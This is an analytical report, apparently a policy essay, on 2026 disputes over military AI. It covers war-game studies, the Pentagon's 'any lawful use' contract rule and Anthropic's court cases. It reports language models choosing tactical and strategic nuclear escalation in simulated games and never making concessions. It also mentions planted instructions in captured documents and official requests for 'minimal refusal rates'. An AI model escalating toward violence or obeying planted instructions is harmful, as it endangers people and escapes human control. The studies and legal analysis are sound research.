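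Four of the models had safety training, and between 0% and 0.21% of their actions were nuclear, depending on the model and scenario. The fifth, GPT-4-Base, had no safety training and chose nuclear actions about 7% of the time. It justified one attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." The safety-trained version of GPT-4 never used nuclear weapons.

GPT-4-Base had neither safety training nor training in following instructions, so Rivera and colleagues' experiment cannot isolate the effect of safety training or show that it prevented nuclear war. The researchers expected GPT-4-Base to be erratic and reported its results separately. Some of its nuclear attacks may have been closer to rambling than to aggression. How the models compare also depends on the measure. In the peaceful scenario, GPT-4-Base had an average escalation score of 19.1, while the safety-trained GPT-3.5 scored 20.9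 because it took many more of the milder hostile actions.

Newer models with safety training were much more likely to use nuclear weapons in a different game. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games with a total of 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once. On every turn, both players announced an intention and secretly chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war.

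At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats of a strategic nuclear strike. No model ever chose any of the ladder's eight options for making concessions. Strategic nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower step, but a rule that simulates accidents by randomly raising a player's action turned it into strategic nuclear war.

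Payne did not test any model without safety training, but suggests that such training explains the behaviour of GPT-5.2. In games with no deadline, the model was cautious and lost every time. In games with a deadline, it won 75% of the time, and the median of its highest escalation rose from 175 to 900 on a scale that ends at 1,000. Payne hypothesises that safety training set a high threshold for violence, which the prospect of certain defeat could overcome. This may be right, but Payne acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can prove it. The deadlines also came with particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed.

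*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) says the results produced "alarming headlines". A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, criticises the totals for each model because they include escalations caused by the accident rule. That criticism is fair, although Payne's text explains what caused the two accidental wars. It does not affect the third war or the finding that no model made a concession, and two accidental wars cannot account for tactical nuclear use in 95% of games.

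Other games have gone differently. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) set two nuclear-armed states against each other in a border dispute. To the researchers' surprise, the AI players at first avoided war, though they did stage nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson conclude that nobody knows what causes AI escalation. If the design of a game can change the outcome this much, the rate of nuclear use in one game is a poor guide to the advice a model would give a real commander.

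War games with AI players also have limited realism. *Playing the Adversary* (2026), a report by George Mason University's National Security Institute on an Arctic defence war game, warns that AI players can behave too rationally and underrepresent leaders' psychology and political volatility. Rivera and colleagues call their study a proof of concept. They simplified the nations and their histories, and actions in their game took effect immediately. Payne says that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions.

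These objections count heavily against using the games to predict wars, but less against using them to compare two versions of a model. Both versions would face the same unrealistic game, so a large difference between them would still be informative. Neither Payne nor League and Dawson report such a comparison.

### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to have tested the same current model with and without its safety training on realistic military work. OpenAI's researchers had helpful-only versions of two of its models in 2025, but their tests were not military. EdgeRunner has its military model in edited and unedited form, but its tests measured refusals and the accuracy of answers, not advice on the use of force.

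A useful comparison would have both versions summarise captured documents, one of which contains a planted instruction, estimate an enemy's intentions from thin evidence, and recommend responses to a crisis. Some of the crisis tasks would have a deadline, because GPT-5.2 changed so much under one. An operator would also order each version to stop halfway through a task. The testers would need to score each behaviour separately, repeat every task many times, and check that the versions differ only in their safety training. Fafuła's comparison went wrong because the file that formats the prompts also differed. A military could make these tests part of its acceptance test for a modified model. Without them, a model could score well on every military subject in EdgeRunner's tests and still treat an instruction planted in a captured document as an order.

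## The Pentagon's "any lawful use" rule

Before January 2026, US agencies that bought AI models generally started from the supplier's own terms. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, explains why in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026). Federal rules for commercial products let a supplier sell to the government on much the same terms as to anyone else, including its usage policy. An agency that wants broader rights has to negotiate for them and often pay more.

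Hegseth reversed this starting point for the Pentagon in *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a memorandum that the Department of War (2026) issued on January 9. He ordered the department's acquisition chief to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by July 8. He also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints" that could limit lawful military work. The contract language changes what a signed contract permits, but the instruction on usage policies affects which models the Pentagon chooses, so it could rule out a supplier before negotiations begin.

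### Whether the rule reaches technical safeguards

The phrase "usage policy constraints" most naturally refers to a supplier's written rules. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, reads it more widely, to include filters and trained refusals. Suppliers often enforce their policies through software, so waiving a written rule does little for a soldier whose model still refuses. Hegseth's other instructions support the wider reading. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and he created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with power to waive any requirement not set by statute. Biddle uncovered a Pentagon request to OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates", which suggests that officials wanted to change the models as well as the contracts.

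Even the wide reading does not cover some refusals. If a model refuses to answer a bomb-disposal question that its maker's policy would allow, the cause is poor training rather than a "usage policy constraint". The strategy does not mention this problem.

In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, proposed a more explicit clause for civilian agencies. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given the government an irrevocable licence, for the length of the contract, to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". The system could not have refused a request because of the supplier's discretionary policies, but nobody would have been required to retrain the model or alter its weights.

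A supplier under that clause would have had to waive its usage policy and probably switch off any filter that enforced it, but could have kept the safety training in the model's weights. The draft included no instructions for cases where the refusal came from that training. The Pentagon's public terms contain no comparable sentence on refusals, so the argument that "any lawful use" covers technical safeguards rests on the January strategy and on what the Pentagon has asked suppliers for.

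### The presidential memorandum

Trump signed NSPM-11 on June 5. Its main requirement for suppliers is that none "possesses the capability" to prevent the use of a system, or to disable, degrade or materially modify it, without the government's approval. It does not use the phrase "any lawful use".

Taken literally, that is a test of what a company is able to do, so a supplier that had never interfered with anything could fail it. But the White House also lets agencies meet the requirement "through contractual clauses or other means", and a clause can only forbid interference, not make it impossible. An agency that relied on a clause would be using a permitted method but arguably wouldn't meet the literal requirement.

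Agency heads must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. They may do so for default, which treats the supplier as having failed to perform, or for convenience, which requires no fault. The order also covers subcontracts, which matters because the military often gets models inside another company's product, as it did with Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System.

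An agency may grant a waiver for reasons such as an urgent operation or testing, but only for a fixed period of at most a year. The memorandum does not rule out renewal. The head of the agency must report each waiver in writing to two presidential assistants within 30 days. A single refusal is probably not enough to make a pattern, but the memorandum does not define how many incidents are, so the agencies decide.

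Lawyers have read the termination order as broader than its text. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) describes it as aimed at AI companies that "wish to limit how the government uses their products", and the Council on Foreign Relations gives a similar account. The policies in question cover reliability, supplier interference, censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, and none forbids a company from negotiating a written limit. An agency could still argue that a supplier can "prevent use" of the system if its contract contains a written ban and a right to terminate. Agencies may well take the broad view, since Trump signed the memorandum during the dispute with Anthropic.

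### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached its agreement three months before NSPM-11. The company lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. It says it does not supply the Pentagon with "guardrails off" models or models without safety training, and will not remove key technical safeguards to improve performance on national security work.

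These assurances come from OpenAI's description of the deal. The contract language the company published covers lawful purposes, weapons, surveillance and domestic policing, but does not mention the cloud or the safety stack. The contract may cover them elsewhere. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), the February 27 contract document has a section called "System Oversight", but the government blacked out all of it.

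The government also redacted a passage on "OpenAI Mission Models" in the same document. In the disputed version that Biddle obtained, that name refers to the models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI could supply such a model without breaking its public promise, because the promise excludes models with no safety training but not models trained to refuse less.

The published limit on weapons applies only where existing rules require human control. In a July letter to Hegseth, the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out that no law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons in war. The limit therefore depends mainly on Directive 3000.09. Tillipman thinks the contract's dated reference to that directive supports, but does not prove, OpenAI's claim that later changes will not loosen the limit. Wording that adopts the directive "as in effect on" a certain date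 would be decisive, but OpenAI has not published any.

The surveillance terms changed within days. The original text ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees then signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, some users boycotted ChatGPT, and on March 2 OpenAI announced an amendment. The new text forbids the Pentagon to use the system "intentionally" for domestic surveillance of Americans, and also bars "deliberate tracking" with data bought from commercial brokers. OpenAI also said it had been assured that Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would not use its services without a new agreement.

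The mention of purchased data is an improvement, because the department regularly buys large commercial datasets that include Americans' personal information, as Warren's letter notes. But the word "intentionally" limits that improvement. An analyst might, for example, give the model purchased phone-location records and ask it to trace a foreign arms dealer's contacts, and the results might include the movements of a dozen Americans. The Pentagon could say that it had kept to the clause because the analyst did not set out to monitor them, but it would still hold a record of where they went. Tillipman warns that the qualifier could negate the prohibition unless the contract defines domestic surveillance to include such foreseeable by-products, or sets procedures for handling them.

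Tillipman is also wary of the amendment's opening words, "Consistent with applicable laws". They could reinforce the ban, or they could limit it to what existing law, as the Pentagon interprets it, already prohibits. But if buying the data is already lawful, a sentence that forbids tracking people with it seems to go beyond existing law, which counts against the narrower reading.

### When a filter blocks a lawful request

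Suppose an officer asks OpenAI's model to rank the vehicles in an enemy column by military value. The Pentagon's lawyers consider the request lawful, but OpenAI's filter blocks it. Tillipman asks which term controls in such a conflict, the permission to use the system for all lawful purposes or OpenAI's "full discretion" over its safety stack. The answer depends on parts of the contract that neither side has released.

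The published wording gives OpenAI a reasonable case, because permission to use a system for any lawful purpose does not obviously oblige the supplier to make it carry out every lawful request. GSA apparently saw the difference, since it added a separate sentence about refusals to its licence. OpenAI's clause also makes the permission subject to "well-established safety and oversight protocols", which could include the company's filters. The Pentagon might reply that the phrase means its own protocols.

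OpenAI runs the filter, so the filter can block a request even when the contract allows it. The Pentagon can then ask for a change, open a dispute or take the work to another supplier. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seems to regard the last of these as the real constraint. He told staff, in remarks Tillipman quotes, that he hoped good models would keep the government willing to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also expected a competitor, presumably xAI, to offer to do whatever the government wanted.

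OpenAI's discretion is harder to reconcile with NSPM-11. A new filter that blocked a whole category of targeting requests would degrade the system for the officers who rely on it, and would probably count as a material modification. If OpenAI can install such a filter without asking, it has a capability that the memorandum tells agencies to rule out. Tillipman suggests that the government accepted OpenAI's terms because they removed the risk of a supplier disabling a system during an operation. But OpenAI's control of the deployment appears to let it do that even if the terms give it no right to.

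Anthropic's arrangement fits the memorandum better than OpenAI's by this technical test because, according to the evidence before the California court, Anthropic could not alter or shut down Claude after delivery.

The government could reconcile the two documents by approving certain kinds of filter update in advance, treating small updates as immaterial, accepting a contractual promise, or granting OpenAI a waiver and revisiting it within the year. Approval would have to be quick, because the January strategy also calls for new models to reach users within 30 days of their public release. Neither side has said publicly which option they chose, if any.

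Prior approval would also weaken OpenAI's control of its own filters, the safeguard it emphasises most. If the Pentagon had to approve each significant update, it could veto a new filter that its own behaviour had prompted. The revised civilian clause that GSA published in June asked suppliers for 30 days' notice of a planned material change but did not require the government's consent, according to the law firm alert by Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*.

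### Google and xAI

Google's April 2026 agreement with the Pentagon reportedly allows "all lawful use" of Gemini on classified networks, and Google agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government asks. These details come from Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, which credits The Information. "Safety settings" may mean only filters and similar controls, and the Axios report does not suggest that Google agreed to retrain the model.

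Google says it remains committed to the view that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, objected publicly that Google "can't veto usage" and was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

Much less is known about xAI, which makes Grok and is now part of SpaceX. It reached a deal for classified systems in February, before OpenAI did. Warren asked Hegseth how the terms of that deal differed from those the Pentagon announced in May, so the Senate evidently had not seen xAI's terms at that point either. Altman's prediction that xAI would agree to anything is a competitor's guess.

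The Intercept found no oversight section in any of the Google or xAI papers that the government released. This is weak evidence that the two companies have no oversight terms, because the papers come from the prototype agreements that began in July 2025, and The Intercept was still waiting for the documents on their classified deployments.

| | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified deal | February 27, 2026 | April 2026 | February 2026 |
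| Permitted use | "All lawful purposes" | "All lawful use" | "Lawful operational use", as announced in May |
| Control of filters | OpenAI, by its own account | Google, which reportedly adjusts them on request | Not public |
| Limits on surveillance and weapons | Some contract language public | Company statement; force of the contract wording disputed | Not public |

### Contracts in place of public law

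Tillipman argues more broadly that "regulation by contract" is a poor way to settle questions of surveillance and lethal force, whichever side gets its preferred wording. Unlike a statute, which binds everyone and passes through a public process, a contract binds only its parties, who can rewrite it in private. In March, the public learned of changes to the surveillance terms for a military AI system from a chief executive's post on X.

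Her more specific objections concern what happens when the parties disagree. The government interprets "lawful" first and acts on its interpretation. Under an ordinary federal contract, a supplier that objects usually has to keep performing while it brings a claim under the Contract Disputes Act. That process can take months or years, and the remedy is normally money. By then the surveillance or the strike has already happened. A supplier can terminate if its contract gives it that right, but termination withdraws the technology altogether and comes after the conduct the supplier objected to.

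Many of the AI deals may lack even these procedures. In 2025 the Pentagon used "other transaction" agreements for its awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. These agreements are for research and prototypes, and they fall outside the main body of federal procurement rules. The Contract Disputes Act does not cover them either, so the parties have only the dispute process, termination rights and remedies they wrote into the agreement. When Tillipman made this argument in March, she did not know whether OpenAI's classified deal was one of these agreements. Papers released since then suggest that it was, because the February 27 document amends the 2025 prototype agreement.

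She thinks the contract terms have some value. If the government breaks a legal limit that the contract repeats, OpenAI can treat that as a breach of contract, whereas it could not normally sue over the constitutional rights of the people under surveillance. She also thinks the safety stack may be the deal's most meaningful protection, since a filter can stop a prohibited use while it is happening.

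The government is similarly uneasy about private power. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, concluded from the Anthropic dispute that the military's rules and policies should not be in private hands, according to Toh and Mullins (2026) in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*. In NSPM-11, the government also argues that previous administrations let the armed forces become dangerously dependent on single vendors, and that commanders need to know a tool will work when they need it most. It places accountability in the chain of command, from elected leaders down to the people who carry out a mission.

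Some of the Pentagon's critics share part of this view. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, told Biddle that it was worrying for private corporations to make decisions in warfare that should be the state's, including decisions about guardrails.

There is also evidence for the worry about dependence. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders relied on Claude so heavily that, if Anthropic told them to stop using it, the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready. The report supports both the government's complaint that one supplier had become too important and Tillipman's point that a supplier's right to withdraw may not work in practice.

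Both sides reject letting a company decide what the military may do, but they disagree about who should decide instead. An "any lawful use" clause gives the decision to the executive branch, whose lawyers are the first to judge what is lawful, but Tillipman wants Congress and the courts to decide. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, makes a related criticism in the Council on Foreign Relations' assessment of NSPM-11. He finds that the memorandum settles who controls a deployed system but leaves open who may set the limits of its lawful use, and he would give that authority to Congress.

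The government can fairly reply that the Constitution and the surveillance statutes bind it with or without a contract, a point Tillipman accepts. That reply is stronger for surveillance, where statutes exist, than for autonomous weapons, where the main limit is the Pentagon's own directive.

### Whether the clause is now standard

The "any lawful use" rule appears to apply on classified networks. On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, all of which accepted "lawful operational use": SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The list includes cloud and chip companies as well as model developers, and one start-up, Reflection, had not yet publicly released a model. Anthropic, which was designated a supply-chain risk after it refused the clause, is not on the list.

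The eight companies accepted the same principle but may not have signed the same text. OpenAI's published clause has conditions and exceptions that Google's reportedly lacks. Warren asked Hegseth for the full wording of all eight contracts and an explanation of any differences. She also asked whether OpenAI's terms had changed since February.

It is also unclear whether the Pentagon met its July deadline for ordinary AI contracts. An early commentary on LexBlog noted that the department had not yet released its standard language, and no official text seems to have appeared since. In October the Pentagon issued contract templates for AI purchases. They deal with truthfulness and "ideological neutrality", the other main concern of the paragraph in which Hegseth ordered the "any lawful use" clause. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes the templates in some detail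 but does not mention that clause. The department may have distributed it separately, or may still be negotiating it deal by deal.

Civilian agencies moved away from the idea, at least for a time. After strong objections from industry, GSA's June revision dropped the licence for any lawful purpose and the ban on policy-based refusals, Pullin and colleagues report. The revised licence covered only the purposes defined in each contract. The final clause, released in October and effective October 19, overrides any conflicting supplier policy or terms of service, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

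## The dispute with Anthropic and the court rulings

Anthropic refused the "any lawful use" clause in February 2026, and by September the Pentagon had stopped using its products. Two federal courts have reviewed the Pentagon's actions in between. One found that the Pentagon unlawfully punished Anthropic for publicly criticising the government, while the other found that it lawfully excluded a supplier that had rejected an essential contract term.

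### What each side asked for

Under the July 2025 agreement, worth up to $200 million, Anthropic was to build AI into the Pentagon's work. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon also granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, while the limits on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare were in force.

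Talks about GenAI.mil began that autumn. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude "for all lawful uses", and Anthropic would not give up those two limits. From December 4 to March 4, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, traded emails and draft contract language with the Pentagon's Emil Michael.

Amodei's reasons were partly technical. He told Michael that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that in domestic surveillance it might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He also argued that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible in surveillance. Anthropic also objected on moral grounds, saying that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In one email, Michael asked Anthropic to trust the Pentagon and its "principle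 of all lawful use cases", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

Michael describes the dispute as a struggle over command. He wrote that Anthropic had demanded an "approval role in the operational decision chain". He later said that, at a meeting on December 4, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for permission to cross one of its limits. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, treated this as an offer to make exceptions and found no other evidence that Anthropic had demanded an approval role. The offer was formally a concession, but a commander who had to call the company during an operation could reasonably consider it a veto.

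The two sides also disagree over a question that an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation abroad. Media reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Michael said the question made him doubt that Anthropic would keep its software running. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use of Claude.

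### The deadline and the designations

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. The act lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires.

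Amodei refused publicly on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X. He added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", even on work unrelated to defence.

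The formal process came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page risk memo on March 2, and on March 3 Hegseth made two designations under different laws. Anthropic received notice on March 4. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic told the appeals court that it did not receive the full determination behind one of the designations until March 19.

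### The replacement of Claude

On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days, until the beginning of September, to remove Anthropic's products from its systems. The order also covered defence contracts. By April 8 the Pentagon had cancelled its own contracts with Anthropic and barred contractors from using the company as a subcontractor on Pentagon work.

Contractors could still use Claude for other customers. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that, in the California case, Justice Department lawyers said the designation under review there would not even stop a contractor from using a generally licensed copy of Claude to write software for a national security system, though the Pentagon could forbid that separately.

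The Pentagon had replacements ready. OpenAI signed its classified deal on the day of the deadline, and by May eight companies had agreed to supply AI for classified networks. In September the Pentagon said it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products" and had removed them from Palantir's Maven Smart System.

### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9 because Congress had assigned challenges to the two kinds of designation to different courts. A company excluded under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, as Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*. Anthropic's California lawsuit challenged the other designation, Trump's order, and Hegseth's post.

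| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the 2018 act |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Key verb | "Subvert" | "Manipulate" |
| Actions under review | Trump's order, Hegseth's post and one designation | The other designation |
| First ruling | March 26: injunction against the government | April 8: no suspension of the designation |
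| Main ruling | August 27: for Anthropic on nearly every claim | September 25: for the Pentagon, 2 to 1 |

Lin's March injunction expressly allowed the Pentagon to change suppliers by lawful means and did not affect the designation under the 2018 act, so it did not keep Claude on military networks.

### The California ruling

To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial motive for the government's actions. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same without that speech. Lin found that motive, citing the officials' own words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance", and Michael had complained in a memo of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

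Government lawyers replied that Anthropic would have received the same designation if it had refused quietly. Lin disagreed, because the Pentagon had accepted the same limits for two years and recorded no supply-chain concern until the dispute became public. The lawyers had also argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a future model whatever the contract allowed. Lin concluded that accepting the clause would not have prevented the designation, so the refusal alone could not explain it.

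Lin also held that Section 3252 did not apply to Anthropic. The statute concerns an adversary that may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system, which she read as covering hidden acts and not an open position in contract talks. Hegseth had to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but he only asserted that none were available. Pentagon rules also require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic. The government conceded that no statute authorised the ban on all commercial dealings with the company.

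Lin found the security rationale hard to believe partly because Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential. But a product can be essential while its supplier is a risk, and heavy dependence on the product makes that risk worse. Michael's friendly email of March 4 is harder to reconcile with the security rationale than the threat is, as are the government's April talks with Anthropic about its new Mythos model, which the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had reportedly begun to deploy.

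Anthropic lost one significant claim, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

### The Washington rulings

In April the D.C. Circuit (2026) refused to suspend the other designation while the case continued, without deciding whether the designation was lawful. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial control of how the military obtains AI during a conflict. They accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but noted that Amodei had publicly said the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected.

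They also asked both sides whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery. The answer became central to the September 25 decision, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes at length. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion for himself and Judge Neomi Rao.

The majority read the 2018 act to mean that a supply-chain risk exists if "any person" could "manipulate" how a product is built or works and thereby keep it from doing its job. When Anthropic trains each version of Claude, it shapes what the model will and will not do. Anthropic cannot switch Claude off remotely, but the majority thought the risk remained because the Pentagon needs new versions, and a future one could arrive with restrictions that deny the military a lawful function. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that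 the Pentagon did not have to show hostility because the definition depends on Anthropic's actions, whatever its motives.

This comes close to treating a supplier's influence over its own model as a security risk. Every company that trains a model has that influence, and the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its refusal of the clause, together with the question about the military operation, set Anthropic apart. The majority's view makes most sense if the refusal is evidence that Anthropic would use its influence in ways the Pentagon opposed. Lin thought open disagreement was too weak a basis for inferring secret sabotage, but under the majority's reading of the 2018 act the Pentagon did not need to prove sabotage.

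The majority also accepted Hegseth's decision to make "a clean break" rather than examine every contractor's use of Claude. Bloomberg Government reported that, at the oral argument in May, Anthropic's lawyer had said the government could instead simply not buy the product. That would have ended the Pentagon's own purchases but not necessarily removed Claude from contractors' systems.

The majority held that any error under the statute in failing to give advance notice was harmless, because the Pentagon had sent its supporting materials on March 19, Anthropic had responded, and Hegseth had refused to reconsider on June 3. The majority also held that urgency allowed the Pentagon to hear from Anthropic after the exclusion. Lin had found no urgency in the California case. She relied on the D.C. Circuit's own August decision about Hesai, a Chinese company that the Pentagon had put on a public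 list of "Chinese military companies". That decision required notice first unless the government showed a particular need for speed.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from nearby words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so it covers only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between meeting the defence secretary's demands and being designated a national security threat.

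Henderson's reading narrows a broad word, but it explains why Congress listed hostile acts beside that word. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's statements describe a different kind of threat. The majority's best answer is that the phrase "any person" is plainly wider than "an adversary" in the older law.

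### Why the courts disagreed

The difference in wording explains much of the split between the rulings. The D.C. Circuit majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition, so both rulings could be correct on that point.

The courts conflict more directly over free speech. The majority agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but found that the Pentagon excluded the company for refusing a contract term and not for its support of AI regulation. Lin looked at much the same history and found that the government had punished Anthropic for public criticism. She was also reviewing Trump's order and Hegseth's post, which contain the most hostile language and reach far beyond military purchasing. But she found the formal designation retaliatory too, which makes the two courts' explanations of the Pentagon's motive difficult to reconcile.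 Had she found only the order and the post retaliatory, she could still have accepted a narrower exclusion from Pentagon work.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider the case, before either the same panel or the full court. It argued that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request.

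The request was still undecided on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed earlier rulings in favor of the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, and a rehearing might not change the result. Until the court acts, the designation under the 2018 act stands.

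### What the rulings decide about restrictions

A supplier may still write limits into its contracts. Neither court ordered Anthropic to drop its limits, and Hegseth did not carry out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court has ruled on whether the government could compel a company to supply a model without such limits.

But both courts accept that the Pentagon can switch to another supplier. Under the Washington ruling, it can also bar a supplier from its contractors' military work without showing that the supplier meant any harm. A company that sells mainly to the public might accept that loss, but one that depends on defence contracts could hardly afford it. Lin's ruling protects suppliers from wider punishments, such as a government-wide ban or a boycott by every defence contractor.

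The scope of the Washington ruling is less clear. The majority's definition could arguably cover OpenAI as well if one of the filters it runs around its military models blocked lawful work. But the Pentagon agreed to that arrangement, and the majority placed great weight on Anthropic's refusal to agree.

Neither court decided whether lifting the limits would be wise or safe. Lin recorded Amodei's view that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, but did not need to decide whether he was right. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the Washington majority left it to the defence secretary to balance the risks of new technology. The courts also had no reason to examine a modified model, because Anthropic's two limits were contract terms. If Amodei had signed on February 27, the copies of Claude already on military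 networks would have kept the same weights and refused the same requests the next day.

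## Arguments for and against letting militaries remove restrictions

People who argue over these restrictions sometimes mean different ones, so an argument can be sound without supporting what the person making it wants to do. Michael fears that a model will refuse in the middle of a battle. Refusals depend on the model's training and filters, but he demanded that Anthropic change its contract. Amodei defended two contract terms partly because Claude was unreliable, but a contract cannot make a model more reliable.

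### Companies and elected governments

Hegseth and Michael argue that only elected leaders and the officials who answer to them should set limits on the armed forces. Because a supplier's usage policy sets such limits, they conclude that suppliers must give up any limit the law does not already contain. In February Michael said he would not let a company "dictate a new set of policies above and beyond what Congress has passed", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026). He also said "We want guardrails", but ones "tuned for military applications".

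However, a company that declines to sell something is not governing anyone. In CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Amodei says that the Pentagon could have bought from a competitor and that he would have respected that. This reply is weaker when there is only one supplier, and Claude was the only model authorised for classified work until early 2026. Amodei also accepts much of Michael's first premise. He thinks Congress should set the limits in the long run, and defends Anthropic's own limits only as a stopgap.

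The argument from democracy is also weaker for autonomous weapons, because the limits Michael cited for them are the department's own regulations. In a letter to Hegseth sent on the day of Anthropic's deadline, the Office of Rep. Whitesides (2026) warned that the ultimatum risked sidestepping congressional oversight.

The CBS interviewer pointed out that Boeing does not tell the military what to do with its aircraft. Amodei answered that generals understand aircraft, while AI is new and changes quickly. That is a good reason to ask the supplier what a model can do reliably, but a poor one for letting the supplier decide which uses are right.

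### Refusals and shutdowns during an operation

The argument from combat is that militaries should remove suppliers' restrictions because they make AI more likely to refuse requests in battle, where soldiers will depend on it and a refusal can kill them. In a January speech quoted in PBS's *Hegseth warns Anthropic to let the military use company's AI tech*, Hegseth dismissed models "that won't allow you to fight wars". *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that after the Maduro raid, Michael feared "some refusal" would leave troops at risk in the next such operation.

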